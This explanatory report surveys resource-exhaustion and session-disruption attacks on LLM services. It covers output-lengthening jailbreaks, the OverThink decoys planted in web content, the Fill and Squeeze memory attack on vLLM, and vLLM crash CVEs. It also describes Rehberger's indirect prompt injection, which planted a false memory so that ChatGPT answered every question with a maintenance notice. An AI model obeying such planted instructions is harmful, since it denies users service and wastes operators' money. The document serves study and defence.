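Researchers also calculate amplification for time, energy or money. These ratios can differ, because an answer 32 times as long may take more or less than 32 times as long to produce, depending on the hardware and what else the server is doing.

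### Forced repetition

Some researchers in 2024 made models repeat themselves. In *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) attacked the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They had the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so they could calculate how changing the prompt would affect the probability of a particular reply. An automated search then found 64 tokens that made the model start its reply by repeating a short greeting.

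The average reply grew from 128 tokens to 6,019, about 47 times as long. The model soon stopped repeating the greeting and wrote gibberish, but it still didn't end its reply. Other strings, each 16 tokens long, made the model end its reply immediately.

This attack required access to the model's weights, and the main result comes from one small model. Geiping and colleagues acknowledge that the software should have limited reply length more strictly.

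Asking for a very long answer often doesn't produce one. Gao and colleagues gave seven models 125 plain requests to repeat a word, count, or write a long article or program. Average answer lengths were under 2,000 tokens because most models refused or stopped early. The researchers attribute this to fine-tuning, because a model tends not to write answers longer than the examples used in that stage of training.

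The researchers therefore changed the models, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on ten examples, one of which had an extremely long, repetitive answer. The training cost less than a dollar. Afterwards, when users asked the models to repeat something, the answers ran to the 16,384-token limit, regardless of how many repetitions were requested. Answers to ordinary questions kept their usual length and quality, so a routine check would probably have missed the change.

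The attacker in this study must be able to train the model and then get other people to use it, for example by publishing it as a custom chatbot. The amplification of about 32 therefore doesn't apply to someone who can only type into ordinary ChatGPT.

### Hidden reasoning

Many products hide some or all of the reasoning that a model such as DeepSeek-R1 writes before its answer. An attack can lengthen the hidden reasoning while the visible answer still looks normal.

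OverThink, which Kumar, Roh and colleagues published in 2025, makes a reasoning model use extra computing through indirect injection. The attacker places decoy problems in public content, and a model that reads the content for another task also tries to solve them. The attacker needs no access to the model or to the user's account. Gu and colleagues report in their survey that a general-purpose decoy multiplied the amount of reasoning by up to 46, and a decoy written to fit the surrounding text by up to 7.8.

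The user still gets a correct answer, but it arrives later and costs more. These figures are maximums, and the attack works only if the assistant reads the attacker's page.

ThinkTrap requires only ordinary customer access. An automated search sends the model 20-token prompts and uses the length of each answer to choose the next ones. Li and colleagues tested it in June and July 2025 on eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and a small Llama model with no separate reasoning stage. They capped every answer at 4,096 tokens. For four of the models, the search used about 10,000 tokens to find a prompt whose answer reached the cap. For the others, it used no more than 100,000. At the prices listed in the study, the search cost about two cents for DeepSeek-R1, and the most expensive search, on an OpenAI model, cost 44 cents.

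For comparison, they also typed 20 difficult, open-ended questions into the same models, an approach based on OverThink's decoys. The results varied widely between models, which suggests that hard questions alone don't reliably cause over-generation.

ThinkTrap's main weakness is that its prompts often fail on other models. Prompts prepared for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output produced fewer than 800 tokens on other Llama models. They worked much better on models from different families that had also been trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. An attacker would probably have to repeat the search for prompts for each product, and perhaps again after an update.

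ReasoningBomb (2026) also works without access to the model's internals. According to Gu and colleagues, its prompts made large reasoning models produce 18,759 tokens on average, six to seven times as many as harmless questions did. The study also reports that the output was 286.7 times as long as the attacker's prompt. A short question that needs a long answer would also have a high ratio, so this ratio doesn't measure amplification in the sense used here.

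An amplification of six or seven is well below the 33.5 for GPT-4o, but the ReasoningBomb answers were longer. The ratio is lower because reasoning models already produce long answers, roughly 2,700 to 3,100 tokens for a harmless question if the averages are comparable. As normal answers get longer, amplification can fall even while an attack uses more computing.

### Why other users may not notice

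These studies mostly measure the attacker's own answer. Whether anyone else has to wait depends on how the server shares its time.

A graphics processor is inefficient when it works on one answer at a time, so the serving engine groups requests into a batch and produces the next token for all of them together. In older systems, a batch finished only when its longest answer did. If one user's answer had 16,000 tokens and another's had 50, the short answer's slot stayed empty until the long one finished, and new requests had to wait.

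Modern engines use continuous batching, which means they can change which requests are in the batch after every token. When the 50-token answer ends, a waiting request immediately takes its slot. The 16,000-token answer continues but occupies only one slot.

Two measures describe the delays other users experience. Time to first token is the wait before an answer starts to appear, and time per output token is how long each further token takes. An overloaded service can take a long time to start an answer and then produce text at normal speed, or start promptly and then produce text slowly.

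Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case against the earlier research in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*. They ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on one graphics card with vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine. When between half and three quarters of the requests came from LoopLLM, an attack that makes a model repeat itself, normal users' time to first token rose by only 3% to 5.7%, and their time per output token by about 7%.

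Their mathematical argument explains why. If a batch has *B* places and the server has enough spare capacity and memory, one attacking request increases the average wait for the first token by at most

*T*ₚ / *B*

where *T*ₚ is the time the server takes to read the attacker's prompt. If that is 0.2 seconds and there are 16 places, other users wait at most 0.0125 seconds longer on average. The length of the attacker's answer doesn't appear in the formula, so under these conditions a longer answer doesn't increase the wait.

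A long answer slightly slows down the writing of every answer in the batch because the requests share the same connection to memory. For every new token, the processor has to read the stored cache of each request, and a long answer has a large cache.

### What happens when the memory is full

Continuous batching stops protecting users when there is no memory left for new requests. The serving engine's scheduler then has to select which requests run and which wait.

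By default, vLLM takes requests in order of arrival. If the first request in the queue needs more memory than is free, it waits, and so do all the requests behind it. A one-line question may wait behind a long document even though there is enough free memory for the question.

Answers also take up more memory as the server generates them, and they may need more than it has. The scheduler then interrupts one answer and frees its memory. To resume that answer, the server must either recompute its cache or load it back from slower storage. A few extra tokens can therefore make the server repeat thousands of tokens' worth of work.

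Wang and colleagues designed an attack called Fill and Squeeze that exploits these two weaknesses. The attacker first fills most of the memory with requests that produce long answers, then sends smaller requests to keep the memory so full that the scheduler must repeatedly interrupt answers. The attacker has only a customer's access and estimates how full the memory is from the speed of the answers they receive.

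The table gives the average time to first token for normal users, in seconds, on three small open models. Engorgio, LoopLLM and ExtendAttack are earlier methods designed only to lengthen answers.

| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 12B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Engorgio | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 | 3.46 | 1.07 |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 | 10.55 | 13.29 |
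| Fill and Squeeze with plain-text prompts | 11.05 | 97.83 | 5.31 |
| Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack prompts | 35.95 | 104.50 | 16.08 |

The plain-text version made waits 75 to 742 times as long on the first two models, which is the study's headline result, and 68 times as long on the third. Each token of normal users' text also took 2.4 to 5.6 times as long to appear.

The table also weakens the claim that attacks on answer length are "largely ineffective". ExtendAttack made users of two models wait more than ten seconds, and on the DeepSeek model it did more damage than the plain-text version of Fill and Squeeze. In these tests it forced the scheduler to interrupt hundreds or thousands of answers, which means it had filled the memory, though it wasn't designed to. Long answers do little harm while memory is free, but enough of them can fill it. Fill and Squeeze is designed to fill the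 memory and, in most of the tests, did so at lower cost.

No single request slowed the service for others. Each run of the Fill and Squeeze attacks took 73 to 555 requests and cost 42 to 95 cents at the prices the researchers assumed. In a simulation based on records of real traffic, the attack cost about 40% less at busy times because legitimate users had already filled part of the memory.

### From the laboratory to commercial products

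Gu and colleagues point out that when an attack makes a model write until it reaches the configured output limit, the amplification depends mostly on that limit, which the product's operator can change. This affects how to interpret nearly all the large ratios. GPT-4o's replies in the poisoning study stopped at 16,384 tokens because that was the maximum. With a limit of 4,096, the same attack would have had an amplification of 8.4, and with a limit of 32,768 it might have reached 67.

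In the survey's machine translation example, 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had an output limit of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs. This gap accounted for most of the extra output the attack could cause.

Writing the answer may also be only part of what a product does. If it normally accounts for a share *f* of the total wait, and an attack makes it take *A* times as long, the total wait grows by a factor of

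1 + *f*(*A* − 1)

as long as the steps run one after another and the others don't change. An assistant might spend 40% of its time searching the web and 60% writing. If the writing takes ten times as long, the user waits 6.4 times as long, not ten.

There is fairly good evidence that customers can make commercial models write overly long answers. ThinkTrap did this with several models through ordinary access, although those models date from 2025 or earlier and their providers may have changed them since. There is much less evidence that such answers would slow the service for other customers.

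Li and colleagues report in the ThinkTrap study that their attack can cut throughput, the amount of text a service produces per second, to 1% of normal. They tested for overload on private servers, not on the commercial services that the abstract also mentions. For ethical reasons, they sent those services only a limited number of trial queries. They reported the problem to the providers in October 2025.

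In one of the study's private tests, a small model ran on four older consumer graphics cards and received ten attack prompts a minute. After 80 prompts, or about eight minutes, the memory ran out and many requests failed. The model ran on Transformers, a general-purpose software library, and the study doesn't mention continuous batching in this test, so the result is weak evidence about services that use continuous batching. The study's introduction also attributes its main figures to a 16-processor server receiving five requests a minute, which doesn't match the hardware or the request rate in the detailed tests.

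Fill and Squeeze is better evidence about modern serving software, but Wang and colleagues tested it on vLLM's default settings, with no limit on how much memory one customer could use. Waits fell considerably when they spread the model over four graphics cards instead of two, and the attack no longer worked with eight. They kept the strength of the attack constant, so a larger, more expensive attack might have succeeded. A large provider has far more than eight processors and can send requests to whichever machines are free.

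A company that runs an open model on one or two GPUs with default settings is a much more likely victim than ChatGPT as a whole. So is an individual user whose assistant reads a decoy. The decoy may disrupt that user's session by causing a long wait or using up their personal allowance, while the service runs normally for everyone else.

The attacks also differ in who pays. Someone who sends ReasoningBomb prompts through their own paid account pays for the output. At $10 per million output tokens, the price Li and colleagues list for Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-2025, an answer of 18,759 tokens costs about 19 cents. With OverThink, the user or the company that runs the assistant pays. If the target is a free chatbot on a company's website, the company pays for the tokens the attacker uses.

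### What limits cost legitimate users

A limit on answer length is the simplest defence, and it works without identifying the attacker, which is useful because detection has done badly in tests. ReasoningBomb got past three detectors more than 98% of the time. Li and colleagues tested software that looks for repeated phrases against ThinkTrap, but the answers it triggered repeated ideas in varied wording, so the server still collapsed after a few dozen attack prompts. The detector also had to inspect every answer, which slowed the service before the attack had much effect.

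The limit on answer length has to be low to protect a weak server. On the four consumer cards, a limit of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, and the server still slowed down noticeably at 256. It remained stable at 128 tokens, about a paragraph, but few people would want a chatbot with answers that short. A server with continuous batching and more memory could probably allow much longer answers, so these numbers aren't a guide for commercial services.

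Any fixed limit also cuts off some legitimate answers, such as a long program or a difficult proof. Gu and colleagues note that this affects difficult but valid questions most. They also distinguish enforced limits from instructions to be brief. In one study, such an instruction shortened responses by about 48%, with little loss of accuracy outside mathematics. However, a model can fail to follow the instruction, and an attacker may be able to remove it.

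Rate limits usually count requests, which is a poor measure of how much computing they use. In the ThinkTrap test, each prompt initially kept the server busy for about four minutes. An attacker sending ten prompts a minute would therefore have about 40 running at once, without exceeding the rate that the researchers considered a typical limit. A lower limit would also stop legitimate users who send many short questions that take little computing. An attacker with several accounts can get around a per-account limit.

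A budget for each user measures the work more directly. Li and colleagues tested a scheduler that generated a fixed number of tokens for each request, such as 1,024, and then sent the request to the back of the queue. This kept the service running against one attacker. But legitimate requests for long answers also returned to the queue repeatedly, so tasks such as mathematical problem-solving became much slower. Several attackers acting together could still fill the queue.

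Wang and colleagues suggest limiting the memory each customer can hold. This would stop one customer from filling the server, provided the operator could recognise when several accounts belong to the same customer. They also suggest letting small requests pass a large one that is waiting for memory. This would help people with short questions, but if too many requests passed the large one, someone with a long document might never get a response.

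Limiting requests to prevent overload can also block many legitimate users, as a test on image classifiers rather than chatbots shows. In the systems that the GateDrain attack targets, small devices send difficult images to a shared cloud model, and the attacker adds to the model's work by making easy images look difficult. The researchers gave each source a budget and gave priority to users who had logged in, but an attacker with many identities could still overload the cloud. They then limited the total work from everyone who hadn't logged in. With this limit, 99% of legitimate requests waited no more than 0.085 seconds, compared with about 1.7 seconds before. However, the system refused 52.1% of legitimate requests from people who hadn't logged in, up from 2.8%.

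Agents need a token budget for the whole task, because a limit on each answer doesn't limit the number of answers. *Beyond Max Tokens*, also covered in the survey by Gu and colleagues, describes an attack that changes the descriptions of an agent's tools so that the agent keeps calling them. The chains of calls exceeded 60,000 tokens, and the agent still completed its task. A budget for the whole task would have stopped this, but it would also stop legitimate work that needed that many tokens.

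## Can malformed input crash the software around the model?

A single malformed request could stop the vLLM engine for everyone using it, in versions that its developers have since patched. The overload attacks on vLLM took at least 73 requests.

The server software has to check the request, split the text into tokens, decode any images and fill in the chat template, a short script that arranges the messages in the format the model learned in training. If the model can use tools, the software also reads a schema for each one, which describes the data the tool accepts. Any of these steps can fail on input that the programmers didn't expect, and some of the faults have nothing to do with AI. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2021* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, describes how anyone could exhaust a vLLM server's memory, without logging in, by sending one web request with an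 enormous header.

Most public evidence about such flaws comes from open-source engines, whose developers publish advisories so that the people who run the software know to upgrade. In *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project*, Sidhpurwala (2025) announced that the project would also warn some organisations before publication, at first only distributors of open-source operating systems. Companies with closed products rarely publish advisories, since they can repair their own servers without asking customers to install anything. The many advisories for vLLM are therefore no evidence that it is less reliable than the software behind ChatGPT or Claude.

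Four flaws from 2025 and 2026 show different ways vLLM can fail. Each has a number in the international Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue.

### Text that refers to a missing image

When a user attaches a picture, the software marks its position in the text with placeholder tokens and keeps the picture's dimensions in a separate list. vLLM also accepted these control tokens from typed text. If someone typed the characters for a picture without attaching one, vLLM counted a picture and looked up its dimensions in an empty list. The lookup caused an error, called an exception, that no other part of vLLM handled.

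Ecosyste.ms' *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote DoS via Special-Token Placeholders* reproduces the advisory for this flaw, CVE-2026-44222, and credits two security engineers at the Chinese company Ant Group. The sender received a 500 error, the standard code for a server fault. In some deployments, the worker process that runs the model also exited and stayed down until someone restarted it.

The advisory says attackers don't need to log in, but its severity score is based on an attacker with a basic account. Either can be right, because the operator decides whether vLLM requires a key. Even if a key is required, a public chatbot may hold it and forward whatever visitors type. A visitor could have accidentally caused the fault by pasting in part of the model's manual.

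### Work that grows with the square of the input

CVE-2025-46560 slowed vLLM down without raising an exception. It affected Phi-4 multimodal, a Microsoft model that accepts pictures and sound. vLLM made room for a picture or recording by replacing its placeholder with a longer run of tokens. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-46560*, the code joined lists of tokens so inefficiently that processing time grew with the square of the input length.

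Joining lists is slow if the program copies everything into a new list each time. Suppose that each placeholder becomes 10 tokens, and that the program copies the whole list so far after every replacement. With *k* placeholders, the number of tokens it copies is

10 + 20 + … + 10*k* = 5*k*(*k* + 1)

This comes to 50,500 for 100 placeholders and about 5 million for 1,000, so ten times the input takes about a hundred times as long. If a prompt with 100 placeholders takes a tenth of a second, one with 1,000 takes ten seconds, and one with 10,000 takes more than 16 minutes. Limiting the answer's length wouldn't help, because this happens before the model writes anything.

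Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46560* recommends working out every position and length in advance. The program can then write each token into the list once, so ten times the input takes only about ten times as long.

### Patterns and templates that never finish

Developers can require an answer to match a pattern, such as a date or a postcode. They write it as a regular expression, a compact notation for describing text. Before the model starts answering, vLLM compiles the expression into states that track how much of the pattern the answer has matched and what may come next. When a pattern has repetition inside repetition, the number of states can grow exponentially. If each extra element in the pattern doubles the number of states, 10 elements need about a thousand states and 30 need about a billion.

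Debian's *CVE-2026-55574* records that vLLM had no time limit on compiling patterns, so one request could hang a worker indefinitely. vLLM can use any of several programs to compile them. One had no protection, and another rejected certain constructions but didn't check how complex the pattern was. The developers fixed this in version 0.24.0 but missed a third program with the same fault. OSV's *CVE-2026-73556* (August 2026) covers the remaining fault, which affected versions before 0.26.0.

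Chat templates can also run forever, because they are written in Jinja, a language that includes loops. Some vLLM servers accepted a template as part of the request. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-61620* describes templates that looped until the server crashed or stopped responding. The vuln.today page *Vllm* lists a similar flaw, CVE-2026-115911, among its October 2026 entries, but it summarises other people's advisories and so is less dependable than the official records. By default, a single worker filled in the templates with no time limit, so one endless template blocked every chat on that copy of the server.

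Even a task that finishes can hold up other users. In CVE-2025-62426, a setting in the request could make the server tokenise a very long text in its main loop. OSV's *GHSA-69j4-grxj-j64p* (2025) explains that the loop couldn't handle any other request until it had finished. The flaw affected versions from 0.5.5 until the fix in 0.11.1, according to *CVE-2025-62426* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

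A visitor to a chatbot normally can't send a pattern or a template, because the chatbot's own program writes that part of the request. These flaws are a greater risk when several developers share one server.

### Images and embeddings that don't fit

OSV's *GHSA-grg2-63fw-f2qr* (2026) describes CVE-2026-22773, a flaw in the server software vLLM that let a one-pixel picture crash servers running Idefics3-type models. The advisory's title gives the cause as "ambiguous dimensions". Software stores a colour picture as a block of numbers with a height, a width and three colour values, but the order of these dimensions varies between programs. Because the picture's height and width were both one, vLLM probably misread the order. The numbers then didn't fit the model's calculation, and the error caused what Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-22773* (2026) calls "complete server termination".

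Some servers also let developers send embeddings prepared in advance. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019* (2026) explains that in CVE-2025-62372, an embedding with the wrong dimensions crashed the engine. Operators who couldn't upgrade at once could restrict access to trusted users or ban everything except text. OSV notes that the ban defeats the purpose of running a model that accepts images.

Normal files can cause crashes too. In October 2026 vuln.today listed a flaw in which an ordinary black-and-white picture stopped the server because its pixel values cancelled out to exactly zero (CVE-2026-115914). In another flaw, CVE-2026-115913, a silent recording of about ten minutes used up the graphics processor's memory and crashed the worker in about six seconds. A user could have caused this accidentally by forgetting to stop a voice message. Both flaws affected only certain models, and vLLM fixed them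 in version 0.32.0.

### How severe the four flaws were

The table combines the advisories with scores from OSV's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), MITRE's *CVE-2025-46560* (2025) and OSV's *CVE-2026-55574* (2026).

| Flaw | Affected vLLM versions | Severity | Who could trigger it | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44222, missing image | 0.6.1 to before 0.20.0 | 6.5, medium | Anyone whose text reached an affected image or video model | 0.20.0 |
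| CVE-2025-46560, quadratic growth | 0.8.0 to before 0.8.5 | 6.5, medium | Someone who could send specially crafted input to Phi-4 multimodal | 0.8.5 |
| CVE-2026-55574, endless pattern | All before 0.24.0 | 8.7, high | Anyone who could set the pattern in an API request | 0.24.0 |
| CVE-2026-22773, one-pixel image | 0.6.4 to before 0.12.0 | 6.5, medium | A user with basic access who could send an image to an Idefics3 model | 0.12.0 |

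The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. Under version 3.1, a flaw scores 6.5 if someone with a basic account can easily use it over a network to stop the service, but can't read or change data. If the attacker doesn't need an account, as with the enormous header, the flaw scores 7.5.

The endless pattern's score of 8.7 comes from version 4.0, which can give the same flaw a higher score. The embedding with the wrong dimensions, for example, scores 6.5 under version 3.1 and 8.3 under version 4.0. The table therefore doesn't show that an endless pattern is much more dangerous than a one-pixel image.

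### A rejected request and a crashed worker

A vLLM crash affects everyone on the same worker, because continuous batching runs many users' answers in one process. When that process ends, the unfinished answers and their caches are lost. If vLLM had rejected the one-pixel image instead of crashing, only the sender would have seen an error.

A developer's typo in a tool's schema could crash a worker in vLLM 0.8. The schema gives the type of each piece of data, and vLLM expected one of six words, such as "string" or "number". Any other word caused a crash. NVD's *CVE-2025-48944* (2025) confirms that one request was enough and that the worker stayed down until someone restarted it. Until then, everyone else using the engine got 500 errors, according to OSV's *vLLM Tool Schema allows DoS via Malformed pattern and type Fields*.

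Adding hardware protects less against malformed input than against overload attacks such as Fill and Squeeze. OSV's *GHSA-3mwp-wvh9-7528* (2026) warns that a single request could take down a host regardless of its planned capacity.

Running several independent workers limits the damage from a crash. If an operator has ten, one crash removes a tenth of the capacity. But if software automatically resends the failed request to another worker, the request could crash that worker too, and then the next.

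### How operators can limit the damage to one request

A server can prevent these crashes by validating input and rejecting anything malformed before other software relies on it. For the schema flaw, the server only has to check that the type is one of the six permitted words. For the missing image, it can check that the number of placeholders matches the number of pictures.

Such checks catch only the faults a programmer thought of. The black-and-white picture that stopped the server was a valid file in a valid request, so a format check would have let it through. Every route to the model also needs the same checks. vuln.today lists several crashes that were possible because vLLM's newer front end, written in the programming language Rust, omitted checks that the Python version made.

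A fix can also leave the underlying flaw in place. NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026) describes malformed embeddings that could crash vLLM from version 0.10.2 until the fix in 0.13.0. vLLM's developers had responded to an earlier version of this problem by turning the feature off by default, so operators who turned it back on were still exposed.

Time limits are a better defence against endless patterns and templates, because it can be hard to tell from a pattern how long it will take to compile. The server can give up after a few seconds and return an error. This works only if the server can interrupt the task, which it couldn't do with the October template flaw. A strict limit will also reject some complicated patterns that would have finished.

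Isolation contains the failures that get past the checks. An operator can run image decoding or pattern compilation in a separate process with its own memory limit, so a crash there ends only the request that caused it. When a request causes an error in the main engine, the engine also has to end only that request and keep running. OSV's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026) describes a vLLM flaw, rated 7.1, in which a request that contained only embeddings failed an internal check and vLLM shut down the entire server.

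Isolating the model is harder, because many users share a graphics processor to keep costs down. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* describes how a particular combination of requests made the engine produce a token number outside the model's vocabulary during generation. The resulting crash cut off every client until someone restarted the worker.

An automatic restart shortens an outage if the monitoring software detects the failure. In CVE-2026-114051, another of the October flaws on vuln.today's list, a malformed request stopped the engine from accepting work, but its health check kept reporting it as healthy. Later requests hung until someone restarted the engine by hand.

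### When the answer arrives but the page freezes

The user's own app can also fail. It has to turn the model's text into headings, tables, formulas and coloured code, often while the answer is still arriving. If the app redraws the whole answer after every new token, the work grows with the square of the answer's length, as it did with vLLM's placeholders. The app then processes about 125,000 tokens in total for a 500-token answer, and about 12.5 million for a 5,000-token answer.

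The page could freeze under this load while the server's logs look normal. Developers can prevent this by redrawing only the newest part of the answer, or by updating the screen a few times a second instead of after every token.

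## Why can one bad input keep failing after a retry?

Context replay sends the earlier messages and tool calls again with each new request, so a faulty item stays in every later request until someone removes it. Claude works this way, and OpenAI describes the same design in its programming assistant Codex.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a holiday packing list and gets it. She then uploads a photo of a map that is larger than the API accepts, and the API returns a 400 error. She writes "never mind the photo", sends a smaller copy and then types "hello?", but all three messages fail too. The app sends all the earlier messages with each new one, so every request still includes the oversized photo and the API rejects the whole request.

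The table shows what she could try next.

| Action | What the app then sends | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retry turn five | Turns one to five, unchanged | The same error |
| Edit turn five | Turns one to four and the new wording | The same error |
| Edit turn two to remove the photo | In most apps, turn one and the edited turn two | An answer, but without turns three to five |
| Delete only turn two, if the app allows it | Turns one, three, four and five | An answer, though "never mind the photo" now refers to nothing |
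| Open a new chat | The new message and any saved memory | An answer, unless the fault is in the memory |

This assumes the app keeps a message after the API rejects it. If the app dropped the message, turn three would work normally.

A retry can help when the cause is temporary, such as an overloaded server, or depends on chance, as with DeepSeek-R1's empty answers. Resending an oversized photo fails every time because the photo is still too large.

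### Refusals and sticky routing

Classifier refusals persist in the same way. According to Anthropic's error reference for Claude Code, the policy check evaluates the full conversation, so a new message in the same session usually triggers the same refusal. Closing the program and resuming the session doesn't help, because the saved transcript still contains the text that triggered the refusal. This is also why the refusal test string, while it worked, could permanently stop a chat.

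A Claude Code user can rewind to a point before the turn that caused the refusal. A user who can't tell which turn that was can start a new conversation, and the old one stays on disk. Switching to another model sometimes works too, because the policy checks vary by model.

Even when a fallback model answers, the flagged turn stays in the history, so the first model would probably refuse the next request too. Anthropic avoids these repeated attempts with sticky routing. After a fallback, the API records which model answered and sends later requests in that conversation straight to that model, provided they have fallback switched on.

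The API keeps this record for about an hour and uses it only for the same customer organisation. The record contains the model's name and a hash, a short code computed from the conversation so far, but not the messages themselves. When the next request begins with the same conversation, the hash matches and the API skips the first model.

A user who asked one question that looked dangerous may therefore get the weaker model for the next several harmless ones. These later answers lack the usual marker of a handover because no model refused anything on those turns. A developer has to check the response's model name and usage record to see what happened.

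Waiting an hour for the record to expire doesn't remove the fault, because the API then tries the first model again with the flagged turn still in the conversation. Anthropic also calls the routing "best-effort", so the first model may run before the hour is up. Editing the flagged turn should change the hash and send the conversation back to the first model, although Anthropic doesn't describe this case.

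### Half an emoji in a saved transcript

Fallback can't fix a conversation whose history is invalid. *Claude Code "400: no low surrogate in string" on every turn*, a June 2026 note by a programmer writing as hexisteme, traces one such case to a broken character.

The text encoding UTF-16 stores most emoji as two units, a high surrogate and a low surrogate, neither of which is a character by itself. When Claude Code shortens very long tool output, such as a log file, the cut can fall between the two halves of an emoji. One half then stays in the transcript that it saves on the user's disk.

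Claude Code sends that transcript with each turn. The API requires valid JSON, a standard format for structured data, and its parser rejects the lone half. The error message shows the same position in the request every time. Reopening the session doesn't help either, because it loads the same file.

According to hexisteme, the repair has four steps:

1. Close the session. Otherwise Claude Code will overwrite the repaired file with the version it holds in memory.
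2. Make a backup of the transcript.
3. In the faulty line, delete every code point from D800 to DFFF in hexadecimal, then save the line.
4. Resume the session.

Unicode reserves that range for surrogates. A program that has read a complete emoji correctly treats it as one code point outside the range, so the repair removes only broken halves and no readable text.

Projects with many emoji in their logs can break again, so hexisteme wrote a script that checks recent transcripts whenever a session starts. The script first scans the raw bytes to rule out clean files, which cut the time for 174 transcripts from 3.4 seconds to 1.1. It skips open files to avoid damaging a live session, so it can miss the session the user is trying to rescue.

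This is one person's diagnosis, but it explains why the error appears on every turn and at the same position. hexisteme also cautions against relying on compaction, in which the model replaces older messages with a summary, because the broken half may survive into the summary.

Compaction can also fail because it has to send the conversation to the model first. Anthropic documents a case in which the user typed nothing unusual, but Claude called a tool by a name longer than 200 characters. The API returned this name in Claude's answer but wouldn't accept it in a request. In Claude Code versions before 2.1.281, the API rejected every request that resent the conversation, including the request to compact it. Newer versions shorten the name when the answer arrives and repair old transcripts when they load them.

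### Images that become too large later

An image that was valid when the user sent it can also become invalid later in the conversation. Anthropic's *Vision* gives the usual limit as 8,000 pixels on each side, but if a request contains more than 20 images, a stricter limit applies to all of them, including those from earlier turns. Anthropic advises keeping each side to 3,000 pixels for such requests.

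A screenshot from a 4K monitor is 3,840 pixels wide. The API accepts it as long as the conversation has no more than 20 images. When the user adds a 21st image, even a tiny one, the API rejects the request because of the old screenshot. A later message with no image fails as well, because all 21 images are still in the history.

Coding assistants reach this limit easily because they take screenshots of the pages they build. In *Anthropic API error*, a post on the coding platform Replit's forum, a user reported that the agent seemed to resend a screenshot for every earlier message. After more than 50 exchanges, a single request contained over 100 images. The limit in the user's error message was 2,000 pixels, so Anthropic has apparently raised it since.

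*Stuck on max image error*, a thread about a December 2025 version of the code editor Cursor, shows how little a user can do from inside the chat. After an image exceeded the 2,000-pixel limit, the user tried a smaller image, then a message without any image, then a copy of the chat from before the error, but all three failed. Cursor's staff recommended starting a new chat and said not to duplicate the old one.

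In *Unable to parse image*, another Cursor user couldn't use a chat after pasting screenshots into it, whatever prompt or model they tried. Switching models wouldn't help if Cursor sent each one the same damaged history.

In Claude Code versions before 2.1.166, a pasted image that the API had rejected could remain in the conversation and cause the same error on every later message. Later versions were designed to remove the rejected image automatically, but before 2.1.299 they sometimes removed the newest images instead of the one over the limit, so the error came back each turn and the new images never reached Claude.

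### When a new chat fails too

Opening a new chat leaves the old messages behind but doesn't clear the assistant's saved memory. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an attacker could use this memory to make ChatGPT refuse one user's questions across chats, as he describes in *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance* on his blog, Embrace The Red.

The attack was a form of indirect injection. Rehberger planted instructions in a document to make ChatGPT save a false preference, that the user wanted every question answered with a maintenance notice. When the user asked ChatGPT to read the document, ChatGPT called its memory tool and stored the preference. The software then added the preference to the context of each new chat, so ChatGPT replied to every question with the notice.

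This is a model-level failure because ChatGPT wrote the notice as an ordinary answer. The failure looked like an outage, so a victim might have waited for OpenAI to fix the service instead of checking the memory settings.

ChatGPT displayed a "Memory updated" message when it saved the entry, and the user could click on it to see what had changed. The user could recover later by finding and deleting the suspicious entry in the list of saved memories, or by turning off the memory feature.

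In an earlier post, *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, Rehberger had shown how outside text could reach the memory. A shared Google document and an uploaded image both worked. Web pages were harder, apparently because OpenAI had added some protection to ChatGPT's browsing tool. He got past it a few times but called one of his two methods "flaky". The posts are good evidence that the attack was possible, but he doesn't give a success rate for any route, so we can learn little from them about how often it would have worked.

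OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "model safety issue" rather than a security vulnerability. He objected that a stranger's document could change data in the user's profile and affect all future conversations. Rehberger has the better argument, because the victim lost the use of the product due to text someone else had written, which meets the definition of session disruption. It makes little difference that the attack worked by manipulating the model.

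#### What has changed since 2024

Rehberger later showed that a planted memory could also make ChatGPT send a user's conversations to an outside server. Futurism reports that OpenAI responded by blocking the route the data took, but quotes Rehberger's warning that a website or document could "still invoke the memory tool".

Two security companies have since found other ways into the memory:

- Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT "Command Memories" Injection via SearchGPT* describes instructions planted in places such as the comment section of a blog. ChatGPT was using a separate model to read web pages, and this model had no access to the user's memories. Tenable's researchers still managed to get memories saved, and the flaw was unpatched when they published the advisory. In Tenable's *HackedGPT*, the company reports that its set of ChatGPT flaws was present with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August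 2025.
- Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a shared file that wrote lasting instructions into ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT then carried out the attacker's task before it answered any question.

Both companies studied data theft, and neither reports making ChatGPT refuse requests. An attacker who can save an instruction to leak data could probably also save one to refuse requests, but this is an inference. The research also doesn't establish whether any of the routes still works in autumn 2026.

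### What the remedies cost

The remedy that loses the least data is to remove only the faulty item. In *You Can Just Fix Claude Code Issues* (2025), a developer's session got stuck because it contained 104 images and the API accepted at most 100. The developer started a second Claude Code session in the folder where the program keeps its files and asked it to remove the older half of the images from the stuck session. The session then worked again, and although Claude could no longer see 52 old screenshots, it still had the written discussion. Removing four images would have been enough to meet the limit, but the next few screenshots would have broken the session again.

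Few people will edit files on disk. Cursor's staff suggested exporting the stuck chat, writing a short summary of its decisions, and pasting the summary into a new chat with the important files attached. In the same thread, a user objected that the old chat contained everything they and the assistant had agreed on about the project. A summary includes only the decisions its writer remembers to include, and often omits the reasons for them.

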